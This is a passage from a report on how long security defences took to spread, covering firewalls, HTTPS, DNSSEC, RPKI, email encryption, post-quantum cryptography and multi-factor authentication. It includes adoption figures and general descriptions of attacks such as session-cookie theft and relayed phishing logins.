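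Even a well-run firewall had limits. Avolio notes that it could not protect a connection that went around it, such as a modem on an employee's desk, and gave little protection against viruses or previously unknown attacks. Ranum and Avolio describe another weakness, which resembles prompt injection. A firewall that accepts email can let through a message whose contents trigger a flaw in a mail program inside the network. A rule about who may connect doesn't prevent this, because the connection is legitimate.

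An intruder who got through the firewall often found little resistance. Cheswick described Bell Labs' first gateway as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". Zero trust was a later attempt to fix this weakness by no longer trusting the internal network.

In 1994, Ranum and Avolio called firewalls a "stop-gap measure", needed because so many internet services had poor security or none. Avolio later called this statement "erroneous". He had come to think that organizations would always need to control which connections to allow, so firewalls would remain necessary alongside other defences. Microsoft's 2004 decision to give each computer its own firewall, even when the company network already had one, fits his revised view.

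## Public key infrastructure: web encryption and the uses that lagged

A firewall can't protect a message while it crosses the internet, where anyone who runs a wifi network or router along the way can read or alter an unencrypted web page. Netscape, the company behind the first widely used commercial browser, released a way to encrypt web pages in the mid-1990s, but most pages loaded in Chrome were unencrypted until about 2016. Some other uses of the same technology have spread even more slowly, though a recent one took only three years to cover most of the human traffic on a large network.

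### How a certificate works

Public key cryptography gives each party a pair of linked keys, one to publish and one to keep private. The private key is used to create digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check but not forge. The hard part is knowing who a public key belongs to. An attacker on a café's wifi could send a bank's customer the attacker's own key and pretend it is the bank's. To prevent this, a third party called a certificate authority issues certificates vouching for the link between a key and a website's name.

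1. The site's owner creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to a certificate authority, along with the site's name.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the site, for example by asking them to publish a particular file there.
3. The authority issues a certificate containing the site's name, its public key and an expiry date, and signs it with the authority's own private key.
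4. When someone visits the site, the browser and the site exchange two numbers, from which both can compute a shared secret.
5. The site sends its certificate. The browser already holds the public keys of the authorities its maker trusts, so it can check the signature without contacting anyone. It also checks the name and the expiry date.
6. The site signs a record of the exchange with its private key. An impostor who had merely copied the certificate could not do this.
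7. The browser and the site use the shared secret to encrypt everything that follows.

The fourth step works even though an eavesdropper sees both numbers. In the original method, everyone knows a large prime number p and a smaller number g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The site picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, they send 8 and 19, and both get 2. An eavesdropper could easily work back from 8 to 6 here, but doing the same with large numbers takes impractically long, at least on an ordinary computer using published methods. Most sites now use a version with elliptic curves, which allows shorter keys.

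*How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) compares an unencrypted web shop to a shop where bystanders can look into a customer's basket and switch the price tags. HTTPS prevents eavesdroppers from reading or altering the traffic, but they can often still see which site a person is visiting and roughly how much data is exchanged. It also can't protect visitors from a flaw in the site itself.

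### The idea in 1976, a product in 1995

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public key cryptography in 1976. Two years later, Loren Kohnfelder proposed certificates in his undergraduate thesis at MIT. The X.509 standard of 1988 set the format that web certificates still follow. It came out of a large official project to design networking standards, backed by governments and big vendors. The project lost to the internet's own protocols, but Bucknall and colleagues name X.509 as the most notable part to survive.

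These dates are too early to start measuring the adoption lag, because the World Wide Web reached the public only in 1991. The best recognition date is 1995, when Netscape shipped its encryption protocol, SSL, in its browser. Aertsen dates the first such software to 1994, which would add a year to the lag. The internet's standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), took over SSL and published it as TLS in 1999, then published the HTTPS specification in 2000.

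The availability date is also 1995, since site owners could already buy certificates and server software. The whole lag in HTTPS adoption therefore came after the product was available, whereas large organizations had to wait more than two years for a firewall product.

### Why most sites did without it

For years HTTPS protected little besides payments. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to payment card industry rules, which required HTTPS for payments. Other site owners could choose whether to adopt it, and they had good reasons to delay.

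Certificates could cost hundreds of dollars a year, according to *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018). Site owners then had to configure the server and make sure every image, script and advertisement on an encrypted page also loaded over an encrypted connection. Browsers might block any that didn't, breaking the page. Large sites had staff for this work, but small businesses and clubs usually did not.

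Site owners also had to keep renewing their certificates, which typically lasted one or two years. If an owner forgot, visitors saw an alarming full-page warning. Visitors to a site that had never adopted HTTPS saw no such warning, so an owner who adopted it and then forgot to renew could look worse than one who had done nothing.

Small sites had a further problem because they often share a server and an internet address with many others. In the early protocol, the server had to send a certificate before the browser specified which site it was requesting, so a server with hundreds of sites at one address couldn't select the right certificate. Engineers fixed this with an extension to the protocol, but Internet Explorer on Windows XP never supported it, and Microsoft supported XP until April 2014. Hosting companies therefore had to wait for visitors to replace their computers or shut those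 visitors out.

The owner gained very little in return for these costs. Aertsen lists some possible benefits for hosting companies, such as standing out from competitors, but also says a company might hold back so that it could reserve HTTPS for its more expensive packages. The risk fell on visitors, who had no say in the decision and would rarely find out that someone had read their traffic.

### Five pushes, 2010 to 2017

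In October 2010, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. At the time, many popular sites encrypted only the login page. After login, the browser identified the user by sending a cookie, a short piece of text, unencrypted with each request. Firesheep collected these cookies from other people on the same open wifi network and let its user access their accounts with a click. Specialists had known about the weakness for years, but Firesheep let people without technical expertise exploit it. Facebook offered HTTPS as an option three months later and made it the default in 2013.

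From June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, showing that governments were collecting internet traffic in bulk. Until then, the operator of a site that handled no passwords or card numbers could argue that it had nothing worth encrypting. The IETF responded by classifying mass monitoring as a technical attack that protocol designers should counter where they can. According to Felt and colleagues, industry-wide campaigns for HTTPS began after both surveillance and tampering had come to public attention, and many large sites then switched. Google also began ranking encrypted sites very slightly higher in its search results.

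Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by a nonprofit, opened to the public in late 2015. Its certificates are free, but automation arguably mattered as much as price. A program on the site's server requests the certificate, proves control of the site and renews the certificate before it expires, so nobody has to fill in a form or remember to renew. By January 2017, sites were using more than 20 million of its certificates.

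Aertsen found that in Let's Encrypt's first year, at least 2% of the world's registered domains used it in a given month. Hosting companies accounted for 68% of the growth, and three companies for 47%. These companies requested certificates in bulk for customers who, in Aertsen's view, would otherwise not have offered encryption. Much of the early growth therefore came from a few decisions that each covered many sites.

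Mirian and colleagues looked for traits that distinguished sites with HTTPS from sites without it. A site's age, how recently its owner had updated it and its server software were poor predictors. The cost of certificates and free, automatic support from the hosting company were better predictors, especially for less popular sites. This is only a correlation, and hosting companies that offer free HTTPS may attract more careful customers. But it fits Aertsen's finding, which came from different data.

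The fourth push came from the White House, which required all US federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. In 2018, Chrome started labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure".

### When most of the web was encrypted

Thompson and colleagues report that HTTPS accounted for roughly 30 to 45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015, and 95 to 99% around 2020. If the share rose steadily, it passed 50% six to eighteen months after the first reading, in about 2016. Felt and colleagues' data are consistent with that estimate for desktop computers, where HTTPS had a majority of page loads by February 2017 after gaining more than ten percentage points in 2016. On Android phones, HTTPS still accounted for less than half of Chrome's page loads then, not counting moves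 within a page.

HTTPS took longer to become common across websites than across page loads. In August 2017, Mirian and colleagues found it on 45% of the million most popular sites and 60% of the top 10,000. Felt and colleagues had found it on 40% of a similar list of a million sites that February. If growth continued at that pace, half of the million sites had HTTPS by early 2018, although the two teams may not have tested sites in the same way. For a forecast about organizations, the share of sites is a better comparison than the share of page loads.

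Counting from 1995, web encryption lagged by about 21 years for desktop page loads and 23 years for sites. It took about 25 years to reach nine tenths of page loads.

The lag for sites ranges from about five to 23 years, almost entirely because of the choice of start date. In 1995, practitioners accepted that thieves might intercept card numbers, but many saw no threat to ordinary pages until Firesheep in 2010 or Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Counting from 2010 gives a lag of about eight years, and counting from 2013 gives about five. The 1995 date fits the definition better, because the attack was the same throughout and Netscape's protocol could protect any page. The later dates are still relevant to agents, because they show how fast organizations move once the danger is hard to ignore.

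It is also hard to say which push did the most to spread HTTPS. Bucknall and colleagues credit free certificates, browser warnings and the federal requirement with finally making it widespread. But 30 to 45% of page loads already used HTTPS in 2015, and Let's Encrypt was not open to the public for most of that year. HTTPS then passed half of desktop page loads before the browsers began their password warnings. Felt and colleagues also cite earlier scans that found the number of top-million sites with certificates rose 23% between 2012 and 2013.

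The giant sites that dominate page loads could easily afford certificates, so the embarrassment of Firesheep and Snowden probably influenced them more than free certificates did. Free certificates probably did more for small sites, where Mirian and colleagues found that cost mattered. The federal requirement covered only the government's own websites, so its direct effect on either total must have been small.

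### The last few percent

After 2020, the growth of encryption in Chrome largely stopped. Some of the remaining unencrypted traffic went to private sites such as company intranets. Thompson and colleagues say that many of the organizations responsible for the rest had never given the switch any attention, though they would not have found it especially hard. Many of their sites used an unencrypted connection only for an instant, to redirect visitors to an encrypted page, so nobody saw the "Not secure" label.

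In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome 154 would ask for permission before opening any unencrypted public site, starting in October 2026. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) confirmed on 21 October 2026 that the warning was on by default for all users, on schedule. Unlike the old label, it appears before the browser connects, when the user can still avoid the risk.

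Google moved slowly to make Chrome's warning about insecure sites the default. It offered the warning as an option in 2022, tested it on a small share of users in 2025, and planned to turn it on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. The warning doesn't cover private sites, and Google says no other browser has made it the default.

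Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall while many home computers were still unprotected. Google waited to turn on its warning until almost every page load used HTTPS, because people would not have tolerated a warning on every second page. Thompson and colleagues say that high adoption made stronger measures possible. A default that blocks or interrupts people can therefore finish a change like the move to HTTPS, but starting with one would have been very hard.

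### Directories, routes and email

Public keys can protect more than web pages. Three other uses have had years to spread, but two are still far from majority adoption.

With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain signs its entries in the internet's directory, and the server that looks them up checks the signature, so an attacker can't insert a false address. Adoption was still in the single digits after 21 years, which Bucknall and colleagues partly blame on a collective action problem. Signing protects nobody unless servers check the signatures, and checking achieves little while few domain owners sign.

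HTTPS probably weakened the case for DNSSEC too. If an attacker sends a browser to the wrong address, the impostor still can't produce a valid certificate for the real site, and the browser warns the user. Mistakes in running DNSSEC can also keep visitors out. If an owner lets the signatures expire, servers that check them treat the domain as invalid, and visitors who rely on those servers can't reach it. Browsers don't show whether a domain uses DNSSEC, so owners can't use it to impress visitors.

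Resource Public Key Infrastructure, or RPKI, protects the routes that traffic takes between networks. Each network announces which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and its neighbours normally accept the announcement and pass it on. A network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can therefore receive traffic meant for those addresses. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom took YouTube offline for much of the world this way while trying to block it inside Pakistan. With RPKI, the holder of a block signs a statement naming the network that may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match.

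The IETF published the design in 2012, and Bucknall and colleagues report that coverage has only recently reached 50%. That is about 14 years, or 18 if the problem was recognized at the time of the YouTube incident. Like a signed directory entry, a signed statement helps only when other networks check it, so real protection may take longer.

Email users have been able to encrypt messages to each other since 1991, when the program PGP appeared. A rival system, S/MIME, which uses X.509 certificates, followed later in the decade. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky and colleagues, 2022) examined the email of 37,089 users at a German university. Only about 5% of them had ever used either system, and they had encrypted 0.06% of all messages. The study covers only one university, but even ten times that share would be less than 1% of messages.

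Encrypting an email takes effort from both the sender and the recipient. The sender needs the recipient's key, and the recipient must create one, keep it safe and move it to each new phone or laptop. No hosting company can easily do this for everyone at once. A company that encrypted its staff's messages this way would also find it harder to search them or scan for malware.

| Use | Start | Adoption | Years |
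|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, desktop page loads | 1995 | Half in about 2016 | about 21 |
| HTTPS, top million sites | 1995 | Half in about early 2018 | about 23 |
| RPKI, internet routes | 2012 | About half by 2026 | about 14 |
| DNSSEC, domains | 2005 | Below 10% in 2026 | more than 21 |
| Encryption by email users | 1991 | Far below half in 2021 | more than 30 |

Adoption in the last two rows is still incomplete, so the true lags are longer than the table shows, and adoption may never finish. The five rows all describe one technology, so they are not independent evidence, and counting each separately in a base rate could give this technology too much weight relative to the other defences.

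### Post-quantum encryption

The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could quickly work back from gᵃ mod p to a. Such a machine could also break the elliptic curve version and forge signatures. None exists yet, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once one is built, so anything that must stay secret for decades is already at risk. Replacing signatures is less urgent, because an impostor needs a working machine at the moment of the connection.

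Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable mathematical problems with ones that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. Websites that adopt it usually combine an elliptic curve method with a new one, ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in August 2024. An attacker has to break both to learn the shared secret, so a site loses little if ML-KEM turns out to have a flaw.

The best adoption figures come from Cloudflare, a company that sits between visitors and a large share of the world's websites. It turned on post-quantum encryption by default in October 2022, according to Heise's *Cloudflare Report*. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that this encryption protected a majority of the human traffic the company handled in the last week of October 2025. By September 2026, it protected about 70% of browser traffic. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic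 Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives a share of 57% for all requests, including those from bots, in the third quarter, up from 32% a year earlier.

Quantum-resistant encryption reached a majority of browser traffic on Cloudflare's network three years after Cloudflare made it the default, compared with 21 years for HTTPS. The lag is longer and less certain if measured from when the threat was recognised. The NSA announced in 2015 that it would move to quantum-resistant methods, which suggests a lag of about ten years. Most browser traffic on the network was protected before anyone was known to be able to carry out the attack.

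The new method spread quickly because site owners didn't have to buy a certificate or rewrite a page. Heise attributes the growth to browser updates, which most people receive without doing anything, and Cloudflare had already made the change for all the sites behind it. Adoption has been slower where separate owners have to act. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) reports that only about 15% of the servers behind Cloudflare, where its customers keep their sites, supported the new method in September 2026. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one counts requests and the other counts servers, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which resembles the earlier one between page loads and sites.

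Certificates are harder to replace than the methods for exchanging secrets. Cloudflare's reasons, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April, include long-lived keys and dependence on other companies' systems. After adding the new signatures, organizations must also disable the old ones, or an attacker can steer a connection back to them. Organizations must then replace any passwords and keys that the old system might have exposed.

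Governments planned for a slow move to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA has estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all of the US government's most sensitive systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. In September 2022, it told the owners of those systems what they would need, with full implementation due by 2035. An executive order has since set a deadline of 2030, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*.

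The timetable shortened again in December 2026, this time because of AI. On 2 December, the NSA urged the operators of its most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the announcement and the reactions to it. The agency said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, called on organizations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat.

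Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always been there, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. Both moved up the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

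Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common public key method, was affected. He may have been erring on the side of caution. If the weaknesses affect the elliptic curve method that browsers use, connections that already include ML-KEM still have a second layer of protection, but traffic recorded before the switch doesn't.

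Anthropic had recently published new results on lattice problems, the kind of mathematics that ML-KEM relies on, which raised concerns about ML-KEM as well. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the resulting attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. According to the joint statement, the newly found weaknesses are unrelated to those results.

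Other companies changed their plans within a day of the NSA's warning. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for being fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve, from 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google didn't say whether the weaknesses involve P-256.

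Site owners have 102 days from that announcement to replace an affected certificate. Many can do it quickly because the process is now automatic, though replacing certificates took more than two decades to become routine on the web. The new certificate must not rely on P-256 keys at the certificate authority, but it does not have to be post-quantum. Google expects the authorities to start offering certificates with post-quantum protection very early in 2027, so most sites have not begun that part of the migration.

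## Multi-factor authentication

A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real bank, but the bank also has to check that the person logging in is the real customer. For decades, most organizations used only a password for this. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity. Among workers whose employers use the login company Okta, the share using it passed half in about 2021, about 16 years after US bank regulators declared passwords alone inadequate for risky transactions. Fewer than half of British businesses had adopted it by late 2025, and very few consumers turned it on when it was optional.

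### The main forms and what they stop

Users can prove their identity with something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), or something they are (such as a fingerprint). Cash machines require two of these factors, the card and the PIN. A password and the answer to a secret question are only one factor, because the user knows both and a thief can steal both in the same way.

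*Online Delivery of Banking Services* (2005), an article from the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, describes an early form of multi-factor authentication, the code token. This small device, often on a key ring, shows a new number every minute or so. The customer types the number into the login page, and the bank compares it with its own records.

Sending the code by text message saves the customer from carrying a token, but it makes the phone number a target. CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication* explains that attackers can persuade phone company staff to help them intercept the codes. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded 2,658 such phone hijackings in January 2016.

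With an app prompt, the service sends a message to an app on the user's phone, so the method doesn't depend on the phone number. Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* describes a version that needs only a tap. But the user can also tap "yes" to a login that an attacker started.

Passkeys use linked pairs of keys, as website certificates do. The user's device creates a separate pair for each site and keeps the private key. At login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it after the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN. The browser offers a passkey only to the site it belongs to, so a fake site at another address can't get a usable signature, even if it fools the user. Security engineers call this phishing resistance, and some hardware keys and smart cards have it too.

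| Form | What it stops | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware code | Stolen or guessed passwords | A fake page that passes the code on at once |
| Text message | Stolen or guessed passwords | The same, and hijacking the phone number |
| App prompt | Stolen or guessed passwords, hijacked phone numbers | A fake page, and prompts the user approves by mistake |
| Passkey | All of the above | Theft of a session after login, or tricking someone into adding the attacker's device |

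### Counting from 1979 or from 2005

Computer users have had passwords since 1961, according to Schulze and Silomon's *Revisiting Past Cyber Security Recommendations*. Morris and Thompson (1979) published the first careful measurement of how weak passwords were, in *Password Security*. They collected 3,289 passwords that people had chosen freely and found that 86% were very short, very simple or in available lists of words and names. Searching a dictionary took five minutes of computer time and turned up about a third of the passwords.

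The Unix remedies all made passwords harder to guess. They slowed down the encryption, so that each guess took longer, and added a random number to each password before encrypting it, so that an attacker couldn't test one guess against every user at once. The system also urged people to choose longer passwords. Some Unix systems asked for an extra code when a user dialled in, but the code, like the password, was something the user had to know.

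A strong password doesn't protect against phishing, because the victim hands it over. By the mid-2000s, attackers were sending fake bank emails on a large scale. In a 2004 survey cited by the FDIC, 14% of American online consumers said they had stopped banking or paying bills online because they worried about phishing. Most internet banking services still asked only for a password.

US regulators responded in October 2005 with guidance that they expected banks to follow by the end of 2006. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* (2005) called a password or other single factor inadequate as the only control on high-risk transactions, such as payments to other people. Banks could use multi-factor authentication, "layered security" or other suitable controls, and the regulators did not require any particular technology.

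The 2005 date fits the definition of recognition better. An organization that took the 1979 paper seriously could reasonably have responded with better passwords, but those would not have stopped phishing. However, the FDIC had reached much the same conclusion in December 2004, Elovici and Rokach traced phishing back to at least 1996, and the 2005 guidance concerned bank customers, not employees. Both dates are worth keeping, since starting from 2005 instead of 1979 shortens every lag by 26 years.

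Companies could buy code tokens in the 1980s, about 20 years before the regulators acted. Consumers had to wait longer, because a token was useful only if their bank or email provider supported it. A better availability date for them is 2011, when Google first offered a free second factor for Gmail, according to Dark Reading's *Less than 10% of Gmail Users Employ Two-Factor Authentication* (2018).

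### Workers

Microsoft and Okta, which both run login systems for employers, have each published the share of workers who use a second factor. Their figures differ so much that averaging them would give a forecaster a number that fits neither company's users.

In 2017, 0.7% of Microsoft's monthly active users used multi-factor authentication. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft* (2022) gives 22% for 2021, and Practical 365's *Slowly But Surely Entra ID Multifactor Authentication is Protecting User Accounts* gives 26.64% for September 2022 and 38% for February 2024. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* reports 41% from Microsoft's 2024 security review. Some of these sources refer to "customers" and others to users, so small changes may mean little. If the share kept rising at its average rate between September 2022 and the 41% figure, it would pass 50% in late 2025 or early 2026,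 but the last published figure is still below half.

Okta's share is much higher. Okta's *Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (2024) put it at 66% of users in January 2024. Liu (2025), in *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*, put it at 70% a year later, using a changed method that excluded regulated customers. Okta's *Use of multi-factor authentication (MFA) nearly doubles since 2020* (2023) implies that only about a third of users had a second factor in 2020, so the share passed half in 2021, give or take a year. The pandemic helped, because employers had to let people log in from home. Okta saw a 15% rise within a few months.

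The gap most likely exists because the two companies have different customers. An employer that pays Okta has already decided to spend money on secure logins. Microsoft's login system comes with its office software, so its customers include many small firms that have never opened the security settings. Microsoft's series is probably closer to the typical workplace, even though Microsoft counted generously and included second factors from other suppliers.

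Adoption in Okta's data also varied widely by industry. In January 2025, 87% of users in technology companies had a second factor, compared with 52% in retail and 42% in transport and warehousing. Adoption was unusually high in India, at 89.4% according to DQ Channels.

Liu found that larger organizations in Okta's data had a lower share of users with a second factor, while DSIT found that larger British businesses were more likely to have adopted one. Both findings can be right. A large company may require a second factor only for its most sensitive systems, and so count as an adopter in DSIT's survey even though thousands of its employees are never asked for one. Also, most of the smallest firms in DSIT's sample aren't the kind that buy a product like Okta's.

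DSIT's measure is the most useful of the three for the forecast about agents, because it counts organizations. It requires only one protected application, but most British businesses still didn't have even that 20 years after the American guidance.

### Consumers

In January 2018, seven years after Google introduced free multi-factor authentication, the Google engineer Grzegorz Milka told a conference that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. On Twitter, 2.6% of active accounts used multi-factor authentication in late 2021.

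Duo's *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor* cites research by Google and the University of California, in which only 3.1% of users turned on a second factor even after recovering a hijacked Gmail account. These users already knew the threat was real. Those who didn't turn on a second factor either didn't know the option existed or thought it too much trouble.

Milka said Google hadn't made the second factor a default because the inconvenience might drive users away. Instead, Google looked at the location, device and time of each login, and asked for further proof of identity when something seemed wrong. Accounts without the second factor switched on therefore had some protection, so the 10% figure understates how many people would have faced a second check if a stranger had tried their password.

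### When providers removed the choice

Microsoft had already made a second factor compulsory for its consumers. From 2013, it gave the user of each new account 60 days to register an email address or phone number, then blocked logins until they did. Microsoft reports that account hacking fell by more than 80%, and that the share of people who could recover a forgotten password without help rose from 16% to more than 90%. Customer retention also improved, although teams inside the company had predicted that users would hate the change. If registration counts as adoption, every established account has had a second factor for more than a decade. That is a loose measure, because Microsoft generally asks for the second factor only when a login looks suspicious.

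It couldn't do the same for workplaces, where the employer sets the rules. What followed is the nearest thing in this history to an experiment on price and defaults:

| Year | What Microsoft did for workplace accounts | Share of users with a second factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Advertised it and sold it as an extra | 0.7% |
| 2018 | Made it free | 1.8% a year later |
| 2019 | Switched it on by default for new customers | More than 25%, after the pandemic began |
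| 2022 | Began switching it on for existing customers who had left their settings alone | Just over 37% by November 2023 |

Making multi-factor authentication free barely increased its use. Microsoft estimated that full adoption would take another 50 years at that pace, but a gain of about one percentage point a year implies closer to 90. Turning it on by default increased use far more, though the pandemic began at about the same time and caused some of the rise. Employers could switch the default off, but more than 80% of new customers and more than 94% of existing ones left it on. By late 2023, the default accounted for over half of all use of a second factor on Microsoft's workplace accounts.

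Customers with the default had 80% fewer break-ins than those without it. The default may not account for all of that difference, because the two groups also differ in size and in how closely they manage their own security.

In 2021 Google changed its mind about consumers and announced that it would enrol 150 million more users automatically by the end of the year and require a second factor from two million YouTube creators. It told Fortune (2021) that it expected to require one from everybody eventually. Kim (2022) reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had met the target and that break-ins had fallen by 50% among the enrolled users. SC Magazine interpreted this as enrolled accounts being half as likely to be broken into as the others, which is a different comparison. Neither comparison isolates the effect of enrolment, because Google chose which accounts to enrol. The effect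 may look smaller than Microsoft's because Google had been checking suspicious logins for years before it enrolled anyone.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, required two factors for most electronic payments and for online access to accounts. The detailed rules took effect in September 2019, but many shops and banks weren't ready, so regulators gave them until the end of 2020 to apply the rules to online card payments. Britain gave its shops until March 2022. Even with a legal deadline, introducing two-factor checks for online card payments took five to seven years from the directive's adoption.

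In 2024, cloud companies began requiring business customers to use multi-factor authentication, starting with administrators, because an attacker can do the most damage with their accounts. Liu lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud service AWS, GitHub and Salesforce among the companies that have committed to this. Okta made a second factor compulsory for its own administration console in 2024, when about 91% of administrators already used one, and 100% did by August 2025. Google planned to require one from all users of its cloud service by the end of 2025, according to Expert Insights' *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Statistics You Need To Know In 2025*. As with Chrome's warning about unencrypted sites, the requirement came late and applied first where most people had already made the change.

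| Population | When half had a second factor | Years from 1979 | Years from 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft consumer accounts | About 2013, by a loose measure | about 34 | about 8 |
| Workers at Okta's customers | About 2021 | about 42 | about 16 |
| Workers with Microsoft accounts | Not by 2024 | more than 44 | more than 18 |
| All British businesses | Not by late 2025 | more than 45 | at least 20 |
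| Google accounts | Not by January 2018 | more than 38 | more than 12 |

### How much a second factor helps

The best-known estimate comes from *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study of workplace accounts. Many victims change their password and tell nobody, so Microsoft can't just count break-ins. The researchers instead used a method from epidemiology for estimating drug use and other things people under-report.

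Specialists first reviewed a sample of accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. They confirmed 1,525 break-ins on accounts with a second factor and 15,195 on accounts without one. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of break-ins the specialists had caught, and scaled up:

estimated break-ins = confirmed break-ins ÷ share caught

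The share was about 2.6% for accounts with a second factor and 0.2% for the rest, which gives roughly 59,000 and 7.1 million break-ins. As a proportion of all accounts of each kind, that is 0.0079% and 1.0071%. The reduction in risk, calculated in the same way as the effectiveness of a vaccine, is

1 − (0.0079 ÷ 1.0071) = 99.22%

The shares caught are small and uncertain, but even the least favourable ends of both ranges give a reduction of about 98.9%. A more serious problem is that nobody assigned the second factor at random. Employers who require one probably take other precautions too, and these may account for some of the 99% reduction.

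The study's totals also imply that just over half of the accounts had a second factor, whereas Microsoft's published share for September 2022 was 27%. Perhaps the researchers counted every account with a second factor set up, while the published figure counted only people who had used one that month. If so, the date when a majority had adopted multi-factor authentication would shift by several years depending only on which of the two was counted.

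A second test in the same study avoids much of the problem with comparison groups. Meyer and colleagues searched a Microsoft sample of 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords and found 7,861 accounts that had a second factor and where attackers had tried the stolen password. The second factor kept the attacker out in 98.56% of these cases. Text messages failed 1.66% of the time, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's app.

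These results depend on the attacks that were common at the time. Most attackers try likely passwords on a huge number of accounts and move on from an account when that fails. Such guessing made up more than 97% of attacks on logins in Microsoft's 2025 review, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. Protection is weaker against an attacker who has picked a particular victim. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks.

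### Relayed logins and repeated prompts

To get past a code or a prompt, an attacker can put a server between the victim and the real site. The victim follows a link to what looks like a Microsoft login page and types a password, which the attacker's server passes to Microsoft. Microsoft asks for the second factor, and the server relays the request to the victim and the response to Microsoft. Microsoft then sends a session token, which, like the cookies that Firesheep collected, keeps the browser logged in. The attacker keeps the token and can use the account without logging in again. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the victim's encrypted connection is to the attacker's server.

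Daily Security Review's *Microsoft* describes a campaign of this type, reported in May 2026, that reached 35,000 users in 26 countries. The emails carried PDF attachments, and victims had to pass a test to prove they were human before they saw the fake login page.

Attacks that use repeated prompts require less equipment. An attacker who already has the password keeps trying to log in, and each attempt sends an approval request to the victim's phone. Some people eventually tap "yes" to make the requests stop, or because they assume a colleague in the IT department is responsible. Apps can reduce the risk by making the user type a number shown on the login screen, which a victim who isn't logging in can't see.

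Attackers sometimes find a login that the second factor doesn't cover. Collins (2026), in *81 million login attempts hit Microsoft 365 accounts*, reports that attackers avoided the second factor by exploiting badly configured access rules, and got into several accounts. Help Net Security notes that many organizations also have gaps around accounts that belong to software. AI agents often log in with these accounts, and a program can't approve a login on a phone as a person would.

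Passkeys defeat relayed logins because the browser won't use the real site's passkey on a fake site. Attackers have begun to exploit the switch to passkeys. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys as a pretext for deceiving people, set up their own second factor to keep their access, and then read email and files.

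Few workers have the stronger forms yet. In January 2025, 70% of Okta's users had a second factor, but only 14.0% used a phishing-resistant one, up from 8.6% a year earlier. That share will pass half in 2031 if it keeps growing by 5.4 percentage points a year, or in 2027 if it keeps growing by 63% a year. Some users with a phishing-resistant factor can probably still fall back on a text message or an app prompt, which an attacker can target instead.

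A single determined employer can move much faster. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication covers 99.97% of user-device combinations inside the company. Microsoft makes the products, employs the experts and sets the rules for its own staff, and few of its customers have all of these advantages.

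## Zero trust

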